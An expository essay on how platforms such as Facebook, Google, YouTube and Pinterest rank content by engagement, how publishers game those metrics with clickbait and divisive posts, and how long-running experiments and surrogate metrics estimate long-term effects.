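In 2016 Facebook began identifying clickbait from the headlines themselves. Its staff labeled thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information that readers needed to understand what the article was about, and whether they exaggerated. Facebook used these labels to train a classifier to recognize phrases that are common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as a spam filter does. It then gave a lower ranking to links from websites and Facebook Pages that kept posting such headlines.

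A classifier trained on labeled examples of clickbait recognizes a style. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) distinguishes clickbait as a style from clickbait as whatever text gets the most clicks, which may not be written in that style. A publisher can drop "you won't believe" and use A/B tests to find new wording that tempts readers just as well, and the classifier will miss it until someone labels new examples. The classifier may also miss a completely false headline written in plain language, because recognizing it requires checking the article.

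In May 2017, Facebook trained separate classifiers for headlines that withhold information and headlines that exaggerate, extended the system to more languages, and began to judge individual posts as well as whole Pages and websites. Judging individual posts makes it harder for a publisher to hide a few clickbait headlines among many ordinary ones.

In December 2017 Facebook acted against "engagement bait", posts that beg for reactions, such as those telling people to like the post if they love their mother or to tag a friend who is always late. It trained a model on hundreds of thousands of labeled posts, ranked the posts the model flagged lower, and penalized Pages that used the tactic repeatedly. Genuine requests, such as appeals to find a missing child, were exempt. Publishers begged for likes, comments and shares because these counted in the ranking, and the 2014 remedy for clickbait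 had given them one more reason to collect them. Posts that start quarrels can also draw many comments, and they need not contain any telltale phrase.

### Whether clickbait declined

There is little evidence beyond Facebook's own claims that these measures worked. Upworthy's decline is the example usually cited. Nickl and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Kevin Munger, report that its posts became less visible and its business faltered after Facebook gave more weight to likes, shares, comments and reading time than to clicks. Upworthy merged with another company in 2017. The ranking change probably contributed, but Upworthy's click rates were also falling on its own site, where Facebook's ranking had no direct effect, and by then many imitators were competing for the same readers.

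The clickbait style persisted. Nickl and colleagues analyzed about 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades and found that headlines became longer and more negative, and that more of them used question words and pronouns as clickbait does. The trend appeared in several countries and in both high-quality and low-quality outlets. *Interrupted time series analysis of clickbait on worldwide news websites, 2016-2023* (2024) applied a classifier to a large web archive and found a lasting increase in clickbait after the COVID emergency and pandemic declarations of early 2020.

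Neither study can settle whether Facebook's measures worked, because both measure what publishers produced rather than what Facebook's users saw. The measures may have kept clickbait out of many feeds even as websites went on writing it. Longer headlines are also not always worse, and printed newspapers had less room for them. But if Facebook's penalties had made clickbait unprofitable across the web, publishers would probably have written less of it.

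### Content farms and page quality

Google faced a cheaper form of gaming by content producers. Hyung-Jin Kim, the engineer who worked on Navboost, recalled in a 2025 call with Google's lawyers and an outside expert that content farms used to pay students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. The US Department of Justice has put notes of the call online as a court exhibit. If each visit earned one cent in advertising, an article would pay for itself after 50 visits. With thousands of articles on a topic, a farm could have a page ready for almost any wording of a query about it.

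Kim started Google's page-quality team around 2008 to work out which sources were authoritative. The resulting score mostly describes a whole site and changes little from query to query. One of its inputs is PageRank, which Kim described as a page's distance in links from a known good source. This makes the score harder to game, because a content farm can produce another article for 50 cents but can't easily get respected sites to link to it. A site-wide score is less useful when a respected site starts publishing cheap articles of its own.

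Kim still considered the quality score hugely important in 2025, and said that people complained most about page quality. He added that AI was making the problem worse, which makes sense if a language model can write an article for less than 50 cents.

### YouTube and others since 2024

YouTube responded to clickbait mainly by switching to watch time in 2012. In 2024 it gave video makers a tool that tests up to three thumbnails for a video and picks the one that brings the most watch time. This resembles Upworthy's tests, except that a thumbnail gains little from people who click and leave.

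In December 2024 YouTube said it would begin removing videos in India whose titles or thumbnails promised something the video didn't contain, especially in news. This rule targets the mismatch more directly than a style classifier does, but enforcing it requires comparing the title and thumbnail with the video. In April 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, said it would limit the reach and earnings of accounts that posted distracting or irrelevant captions. In February 2026 Google announced an update to Discover, its feed of articles on phones, meant to show less sensational content and clickbait. As with Facebook's earlier measures, outsiders have no good way to check the results.

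### A model of quality and gaming

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, work out what happens when producers can choose both quality and gaming. Each of two or more producers makes one item with some amount of quality, q, and some amount of gaming, g. In the simplest version:

engagement = q + g

cost to the producer = q + γg

benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

The cost of gaming, γ, is less than 1, so raising engagement costs a producer less through gaming than through quality. A user's tolerance for gaming is t, and α is the value of an item made with no effort. The platform shows each user the item with the highest engagement, excluding items with a negative benefit because the user would refuse them. A producer's earnings equal the fraction of users who see its item.

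A producer will therefore add gaming until any more would make the user refuse the item. After that, the producer can only raise engagement by adding quality, which then lets the producer add more gaming. Quality and gaming therefore rise together, so the best items are also heavily gamed.

An example with two producers shows how this affects users. Let t and α both be 1 and let gaming be free. An item of quality q can then contain gaming of up to q + 1 before the user refuses it. If both producers settled on the same quality, either could win every user by raising its quality slightly. In equilibrium, where neither producer could do better by changing strategy alone, they therefore choose quality at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The table gives the average for the item the user sees.

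| Ranking | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality, but the gaming cancels all of that quality's value to the user. Under random ranking, effort on quality or gaming is wasted, so producers make plain items. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is always worse for users than random ranking when users are alike and α is positive. When users differ in their tolerance for gaming, engagement ranking can be better or worse than random ranking.

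Making gaming harder can lower quality. If γ rises from 0 to 0.5 in the example, the average quality users see falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because producers spend much of their effort on gaming that used to take none. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking metric, since secrecy makes gaming harder. But the same change in γ slightly raises the user's benefit, from 0 to 0.08, because it also reduces gaming. Quality alone is therefore a poor guide to whether publishing the metric would help users. Facebook's classifiers instead reduce the reward for gaming, which moves the ranking toward the last row of the table.

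Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than quality ranking when users differ widely in how much gaming they tolerate. Each producer then targets one of N groups, instead of competing for all users as it would under quality ranking. It can expect to win only about 1/N of the users, so it puts very little effort into quality.

In the model, users know what an item is worth to them before they open it, but clickbait works because real users don't. For clickbait, Immorlica and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as quitting the platform. But people rarely quit over one bad article, so producers can push the benefit to users below zero for some time, and users may do worse than the model predicts. On the other hand, the model leaves out producers' reputations. If readers learned to ignore Upworthy's headlines, as the falling click rates suggest, real producers have a reason for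 restraint.

The case for random ranking also depends on effortless items having some value to users. If α is zero or less, users get nothing under either ranking, and a 50-cent article may be worth close to nothing.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and gaming in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. They used a tweet's anger as a measure of gaming and its number of likes as a measure of quality. The two had a weak positive correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. This is doubtful evidence for the model, since people may like a tweet because it is angry.

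No platform can observe quality directly, so the last row of the table is an ideal. Immorlica and colleagues suggest approximating it by asking some users what they thought of the content, and argue that even a noisy approximation might be worth trying for a platform that cares only about engagement.

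## Internal documents on Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Even after Facebook began penalizing clickbait, its feed still favored posts that people would react to. In January 2018 the company changed the feed to promote posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), so a conversation between friends would count for far more than a like. The change was in effect a test of whether optimizing for a better-chosen kind of engagement would avoid the problems of the earlier kinds.

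Much of what Facebook's staff wrote about the results became public in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) describes more than 1,300 research reports, proposals, presentations and employee discussions that Frances Haugen, a former member of the company's Civic Integrity team, shared with Congress and the press.

### Two motives

Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the change was meant to improve users' well-being. Research suggested that passively consuming media on Facebook, especially video, was worse for people than interacting with others. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced that the ranking would predict which posts users might want to discuss with friends. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and presented this as a sacrifice.

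Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in the documents, which was employees' fear that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. One employee combined the two motives in a training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

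Concern for users' well-being and concern about falling activity are compatible motives, but the first suggests measuring success by asking users how they feel, and the second by counting comments. Facebook ran surveys, but the score it built counted interactions.

### How the score worked

According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook built the first version in just over a month. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the person resharing and that person's friends.

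Staff also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes and others extra comments to predict how many more posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well a reaction kept people posting, which is different from how much readers benefited. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noted that the surveys didn't seem to include questions about the content of posts or comments.

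These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that an RSVP earned 30 points. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols, so an insult of that length earned as many points as a condolence. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

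Suppose 1,000 people see a friend's holiday photo, and it gets 100 likes, 10 "love" reactions and 4 significant comments. If interactions between friends count in full, the photo scores 100 + 50 + 120, or 270 points. Another 1,000 people see a politician's attack on an opponent, and it gets 20 likes, 40 "angry" reactions and 30 significant comments, all from strangers. The attack scores (20 + 200 + 900) × 0.3, or 336 points. It scores higher than the photo despite the lower weight for strangers, even if most of the comments are complaints about it.

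Facebook used these points to measure its success, and the feed used predictions of interactions to raise the total. One prediction, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank higher because it was likely to start an argument among people who saw it later in the chain.

### What changed after the launch

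By Facebook's own measures, the new goal worked at first. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz read an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that rose. Both can be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook.

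The gains were uneven and didn't last. In April 2018, staff found that the change was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had become worse. But they found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, so favoring friends seems to have helped. The problems came mainly from the weight given to comments and reshares.

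Producers adapted too. In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content. That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw similar patterns for other popular publishers. This was only a correlation, and a shocking story can cause both the clicks and the angry comments.

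Political parties made similar complaints. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but "you use what works". Staff heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India.

Peretti and the parties had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm. But they also admitted to conduct that made them look bad, and the accounts from several countries are consistent. An ordinary A/B test would not have detected this kind of response.

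Other evidence from Spain is weaker. Hagey and Horwitz cite a count by the security firm Constella Intelligence, in which insults and threats on public political pages rose 43% over 15 months. The period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017, before the ranking change, and those clashes could explain the rise.

### The weight of an angry face

Facebook had introduced its reaction emojis before MSI, and from 2017 it treated each one as worth five likes. Its staff reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than pressing "like" and shows a stronger response. But a strong response can also be disapproval, and Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" to show dislike, which would have made Facebook show them more of the content they disliked.

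Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace how the weights changed:

| Date | "Angry" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Metz dates the plan for the last change to around October 1. In 2019, data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on political and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed weighting emotions differently that year, but the company dropped the idea at the last minute. Later research also showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. The final decision was partly about appearances, since staff asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

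Reason (2021) and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the focus on anger was misleading, because "love" had the same five-point weight and was far more common. In 2020 users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. The objection is right about the average post, but ranking depends on which posts get the points. If angry reactions are concentrated on misinformation, even a small share of the total points can push those posts up.

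After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. But Facebook changed other weights at about the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, so the angry reaction's new weight may not explain all of the improvement.

Comments already counted for much more than angry reactions. In the example above, if nothing else changes, the new weights lower the photo's score from 270 to 240 and the attack's from 336 to 276, so the attack still scores higher.

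### Fixes for civic and health posts

Some staff wanted to limit how posts spread instead of changing the value of each reaction. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing "deep reshares", posts that reach people who aren't friends or followers of the original author. In early tests, giving downstream MSI a smaller role for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

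Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. She wrote afterward that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook would therefore reject a fix for a fault in MSI if the fix materially reduced MSI.

The narrow fix also depended on recognizing which posts were civic. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, one of the leaked documents, explains that Facebook's classifier missed many civic posts in countries at risk of violence. Staff planned a one-month test on 4% of users in those countries, with a quarter of them as a comparison group. The test would compare three changes: slowing posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, ranking posts lower if users had already passed them along several times ("deep reshares"), and dropping the downstream prediction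 for all topics. None of these changes required identifying a post's topic. The document is only a plan, although one employee commented that ranking deep reshares lower had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

Facebook's penalty for a bad post could cut its ranking score in half, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred points, while a few scored as high as a billion. Halving a score that high would still leave the post at the top of the feed.

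In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Jonathan Stray, who coauthored the Cunningham workshop paper, said in an interview for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that two other platforms had also given engagement less weight in ranking political content.

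### Meta's reply

Facebook said the metric's aim was to prioritize posts that inspire interactions, "particularly conversations, between family and friends". A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She said Facebook had drawn on a significant amount of research, tested several versions before launch and kept refining the formula.

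Another spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such problems.

The documents are a partial record. Haugen had worked on civic integrity, and someone on the advertising or video teams would probably have collected different documents. Some of the contents are also opinions, such as an employee's comment that the ranking had polarized their mother, and these are weaker evidence than an experiment. Selection matters less for the internal experiments, because leaving out other documents doesn't change what happened when Facebook reduced downstream MSI for health posts.

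Stone is responding to a stronger claim than most of the documents support. The documents are good evidence that particular terms in the formula spread false content, and decent evidence that publishers and political parties adapted to the formula. They are much weaker evidence that the 2018 change made users more hostile to each other. Outside experiments on Facebook's feed address that question more directly.

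### The 2026 trials

Later lawsuits have put more of Meta's internal documents on record, mostly about young people on Instagram. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. The jury awarded her $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70%, as CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and the jury was told to disregard the content of the posts she saw.

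Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes some of the documents jurors saw. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to rival apps, although the minimum age was 13. Both documents concern retention, a measure that can mislead. In Instagram research leaked in 2021, teenagers wished they could spend less time on the app but felt unable to stop, so some were coming back against their own wishes.

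Meta argued the woman's difficulties came from a turbulent home life, and said teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. Its verdict, which was not unanimous, is little evidence of whether MSI worked. The Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that the company appealed in July.

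The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case. The state argued that the company had ignored internal warnings while putting engagement and profit first, according to Thubron's *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial*. Meta said it would also appeal that verdict. In August, it reached a $17 billion settlement with a group of states, which ended a federal trial in California before Zuckerberg could testify, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

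### How Meta describes its ranking now

Meta now says that Facebook's feed uses more than 100 prediction models and that the overall goal is to make the app valuable to people in the long term. For posts from friends, groups and pages that a user follows, it sorts the main predictions into groups by how well they indicate value. The first group includes the chance that the user will "meaningfully interact" with a post, which can now include time spent viewing it. It also includes the number of further comments or replies a post will get if the user comments on or shares it, which resembles the old downstream prediction.

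Meta also surveys users about whether posts were worth their time and predicts how others would answer, but it lists that prediction in a lower group. The company doesn't publish the weights. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix in 2024 that engagement terms still dominated ranking.

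## Long-running experiments and short-term predictors of long-term effects

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Bing's managers judged its progress by its share of all searches and its revenue, so the bug looked like a great success. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain that people searched again when they couldn't find an answer, and clicked more ads because the ads looked more relevant next to bad results. Given time, many of those users would have moved to a competitor.

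To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether a change is good. Queries per session should usually fall when search improves, although they also fall when people give up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often.

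Suppose 100 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 2,000 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.3 brings the total to 2,300. If the same users later come back only 8 times a month, the total drops to 1,840.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of the criterion it uses to judge its experiments. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book on online experiments, describes how Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience.

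Sessions per user is hard to measure precisely, and running a test longer doesn't help much. A longer test includes more users, which normally improves precision, but at Bing the gap between light and heavy users also widened over a month, which almost exactly canceled the benefit. A company that wants more precision on this metric needs more users per day.

Longer tests can still detect effects that take time to develop, but Kohavi and colleagues found that most of the trends people think they see in the first few days are noise. They found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction because users had gotten used to a feature or tired of it. A two-week test therefore usually shows the correct direction of the effect on the metric it measures. In the Bing case, the metric was wrong from the first day. Advertising is different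 because users can take months to change how they respond to ads.

### Learning to ignore ads

People who see many poor ads gradually stop looking at ads, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. The opposite, where good ads lead people to click more, is sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured both.

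Simply running an A/B test for longer did not isolate the slow effect of users learning, because the immediate effect of showing more ads varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine. Even small variations can hide the slower effect. Correcting for these variations with statistical models proved basically impossible.

Google shows one group of users extra ads for about three months while another group sees the usual number. It then shows both groups the same version of the page. Because Google assigned the users at random, any remaining difference in how the groups respond to ads must come from what they saw during those three months.

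This produces no result until the three months are over. To track the learning as it happens, Google added another group, drawn anew each day from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the usual ads. On any given day, both groups saw the extra ads, but the long-term group had been seeing them for weeks, while the daily group had hardly ever seen them before.

Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 3% at once, but users eventually learn to click on ads 4% less. The combined effect is

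1.03 × 0.96 = 0.989

so the extra ads end up costing Google 1.1% of its revenue. In ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, Hohnhold and colleagues found that the learned effect approached its final level along a roughly exponential curve. If users in the example complete half of their learning every 30 days, revenue develops as follows:

| Days of exposure | Learned effect | Net effect on revenue |
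|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +3.0% |
| 14 | −1.1% | +1.9% |
| 30 | −2.0% | +0.9% |
| 56 | −2.9% | 0.0% |
| 90 | −3.5% | −0.6% |
| Eventually | −4.0% | −1.1% |

A two-week test would end six weeks before the gain disappeared.

Google tracked people by browser cookies, so these studies cover only users who kept the same cookie for months. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have produced the effects by itself, because ad quality reliably predicted how users would change and larger changes in treatment had larger effects. That is a good reason to think the learning is real, but people who often delete their cookies may not learn at the same rate.

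The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), traces blindness and sightedness to the quality of the ads users had seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages they linked to. Based on these findings, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, with more emphasis on whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

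Internal slides from the antitrust case against Google (2023) show the basic form of the auction adjustment:

value of showing an ad = bid × predicted click-through rate − β

Here β is the "blindness" cost. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click and β is 2 cents. If users have a 5% chance of clicking the ad, showing it is worth 3 cents. If they have a 1% chance, showing it is worth −1 cent, so Google should leave it off the page even though the advertiser would pay.

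The slides also describe a project called Melting Pot, which sharply reduced the number of ads. Revenue per thousand searches fell a lot at first as a result but recovered after several weeks, while total revenue took several months. People also seemed to learn to search about 0.4% more. A company that relied on two-week revenue tests would have canceled the project.

### Ads on Pandora and notifications on Facebook

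Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran a much longer test, described in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018). Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine treatment groups with different amounts of advertising and kept them in those groups for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest.

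Listening time on Pandora fell almost linearly as the number of ads per hour rose. Listeners with more ads also used the service on fewer days and were less likely to be using it in the final month. It made little difference whether Pandora added more commercial breaks or put more ads in each break. More ads did lead some people, especially older listeners, to pay for the ad-free version.

The full test found three times as much sensitivity to ads as a one-month test would have. A difference that large can reverse a decision. Suppose a plan for more ads raises revenue per hour of listening by 2%. If listening falls by 1%, as it might in a one-month test, total revenue rises by about 1% (1.02 × 0.99 = 1.010). If listening eventually falls by 3%, total revenue drops by about 1% (1.02 × 0.97 = 0.989).

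*Notifications: why less is more*, a 2022 post by Facebook analysts, describes a test whose short-term effect later reversed. Facebook sent a random group of users only the few notifications it expected them to care about most, and compared them with users who got the normal number. The group with fewer notifications visited less at first, but the loss shrank over the following months. After about a year, the group was using Facebook more than the comparison group and was more satisfied. One plausible reason is that people who get fewer notifications give each one more attention and are less likely to turn them all off. This is the company's own account of a test that outsiders can't repeat, but Facebook had no obvious reason to want notifications to look less useful.

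Pandora and Facebook could see these effects because they kept the same users in the same groups for a long time. Companies can do the same for many changes at once with a long-term holdout, a random group of users who don't get the changes for months or years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that a platform like Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests every day and keeps a holdout to measure their cumulative effect. A hundred launches that each appeared to raise visits by 0.1% should together add about 10%. If the gap between the holdout and everyone else is only 4%, the individual tests overstated the gains or the gains faded.

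Collis and his colleagues used one of these groups, the 0.5% of users to whom Facebook has shown no ads since 2013. In 2022 they surveyed more than 53,000 users with and without ads, using choices with real consequences to measure how much they valued Facebook, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. This seems at odds with the results from Google and Pandora, but the studies measured different things. Someone can listen to less radio because of the ads and still value having it just as much. Ads are also easier to scroll past in a feed than to skip on the radio.

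### Predicting the long-term effect

Few companies can wait 21 months for each decision. The usual alternative is a surrogate metric, a short-term measure used to predict a change's effect on a long-term outcome. Bing's sessions per user is an informal example. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) developed a more systematic version that combines many short-term measures into one prediction.

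Let Y be the long-term outcome, such as whether someone still subscribes after a year, and let S be the short-term measures. The company first uses past data, which include both, to estimate the average outcome for people with each set of short-term results:

h(s) = E[Y | S = s]

It then runs a short experiment, calculates h(S) for every user, and compares the averages in the two groups:

estimated effect = E[h(S) | treatment] − E[h(S) | control]

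Suppose that in past data, 80% of people who visited often in their first two weeks still subscribed a year later, compared with 40% of everyone else. In a new test, 52% of the treatment group and 50% of the control group visit often. The index predicts that 60.8% of the treatment group will still subscribe after a year (0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 40%), compared with 60.0% of the control group, an effect of 0.8 percentage points.

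To see when this is correct, write the true average outcome in the treatment group as a sum over the possible short-term results:

E[Y | treatment] = Σ P(S = s | treatment) × E[Y | S = s, treatment]

The experiment measures the first factor directly, but nobody knows the second one yet. The index replaces it with h(s), and does the same for the control group. Athey and colleagues show that this works under three conditions:

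- The company assigned users to the groups at random, or took account of everything that affected both the assignment and the outcome.
- Among people with the same short-term results, the treatment makes no further difference to the long-term outcome.
- People with the same short-term results have the same average long-term outcome in the new test as in the past data.

An A/B test satisfies the first condition by design. The second is the most demanding because it requires the whole effect to pass through the short-term measures.

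Facebook's notifications show how it can fail. Continuing the invented example, suppose sending fewer notifications cuts the share of frequent visitors from 50% to 47%. The index predicts a loss of 1.2 points. But suppose it also annoys people less, which raises the chance of staying by 3 points for both groups, to 83% for frequent visitors and 43% for infrequent ones. The true average is then 0.47 × 83% + 0.53 × 43%, or 61.8%, a gain of 1.8 points. The index misses this because it doesn't measure annoyance. Adding such a measure, like whether people turned off their notifications, might fix the problem.

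The second condition can also fail when the treatment affects only visits. Frequent visitors may stay subscribed because they were enthusiastic from the start, rather than because they visited often. Suppose clickbait draws some lukewarm users into visiting often, but their chance of staying remains 40%. The index again predicts a gain of 0.8 points, while the true effect is zero. The treatment group's frequent visitors now include more lukewarm users, so only about 78.5% of the group's frequent visitors stay, compared with 80% in the past data. This is a serious problem for engagement metrics because enthusiastic users do more of almost everything.

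Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training program in California. Using employment rates from the first year and a half, they could predict the program's average effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the actual outcomes. The method can be more precise because it leaves out later changes in people's lives that are unrelated to their short-term results. A job program is a favorable case, though, because early employment is much more closely related to later employment than clicking on a video is to subscribing a year later.

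Google's models of ads blindness are a similar shortcut. They use the quality of the ads in a short test to predict what users will learn. Hohnhold and colleagues had few long-term studies to fit the models to, and they found changes to the page's design much harder to predict than changes to which ads appeared. According to the Google slides, the predictions hold for small variations in the short-term metrics, so an unusual change still needs a long test.

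### A check against past tests at Netflix

A company that has kept the results of its long tests can check whether a surrogate would have led to the same decisions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix*. They used data from the first 14 days of 1,098 test arms (the separate versions in a test) to predict effects at day 63, then compared the predictions with the measured effects. Their simple models predicted the long-term outcome from early observations of the same outcome.

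The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach because most changes that companies test have little or no detectable effect. If nine out of ten arms had no effect, always predicting "no effect" would be right 90% of the time.

Finding the changes worth launching is a harder test for the index, which identified between 65% and 79% of the arms with a significant positive effect at day 63. A company that relied on it would have missed about a fifth to a third of its successful changes, but it would have had results seven weeks sooner. That may be worthwhile for a company with many ideas to test. However, 63 days is short compared with the tests at Pandora and Facebook, so the results are limited evidence about effects that take a year to appear.

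### Return visits at Pinterest

Pinterest, where people save pictures and links to personal collections, has recently built predictors of return visits into its ranking. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) found in *Save, Revisit, Retain* that users tapped on about 9% of their saved items within a week. People who returned to a saved item sooner were active on more days over the following month.

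That finding is observational, and Jiang and colleagues point out that active users may simply be quicker to return. They then added to the ranking score the predicted chance that a user will save an item and return to it within a week. From April to June 2025 they tested the new ranking with about 12 million users in each group. Taps on saved items within a week rose by 1.18% per user, total time on Pinterest by 0.39%, and active users by 0.10%.

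The experiment is good evidence that the new ranking slightly increased activity over two months. It doesn't establish that returning to saved items was the reason, because people also saved 0.94% more items, and the new model included other new information about the items.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for predictors more broadly. They studied Pinterest users who had been active no more than one day a week for two weeks, and asked which behavior on a given day came before a lasting increase in activity. About 4% of these users went on to be active at least three days a week for two weeks. Given one user who made this change and one who didn't, their model correctly told them apart 65% to 70% of the time.

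Some results changed direction depending on how Wang and colleagues adjusted for users' past behavior. Clicks and light browsing across many topics were positive signs when they compared each count with the user's own history, but negative when they measured actions per item shown, because people who scroll a lot also click a lot. Saving items and exploring related ones stayed positive under both methods. People also came back about two and a half hours sooner after longer sessions. All of this is observational, and a person planning a kitchen will save more, stay longer and come back sooner whatever Pinterest shows them.

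Wang and colleagues used these findings to choose what to test in live experiments. In one experiment, the ranking penalized items that people opened and abandoned in less than a second. The first version improved the overall numbers on the home feed, but less active users engaged less and trended toward fewer return visits. Among the most active users, the chance of a save or another useful action rose sharply after about a second of viewing, but among less active users it already rose at about half a second, so the one-second cutoff was too long for them. The second version lowered the cutoff to half a second for less active users. Over a month, total time on Pinterest rose by 0.35%, and the number of active users trended upward in both groups.

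Most of the live experiments ran for three or four weeks, so even these tests of long-term predictors were fairly short. Pinterest's main measure of success was also easy to meet, since it counted a session as successful if the user did almost anything, including opening an item or searching.

### What long experiments miss

Long tests are hard to run partly because retention changes so little that detecting a change takes many users. Suppose half of all users are active on a given day, and a new ranking raises that by 0.1%, from 50% to 50.05%. With a million users in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 percentage points, which is larger than the effect. With 12 million, as in Jiang and colleagues' test, it is about 0.02 points, which is just enough to detect the effect. A company also has to keep the old version running throughout the test and withhold a possible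 improvement from the comparison group.

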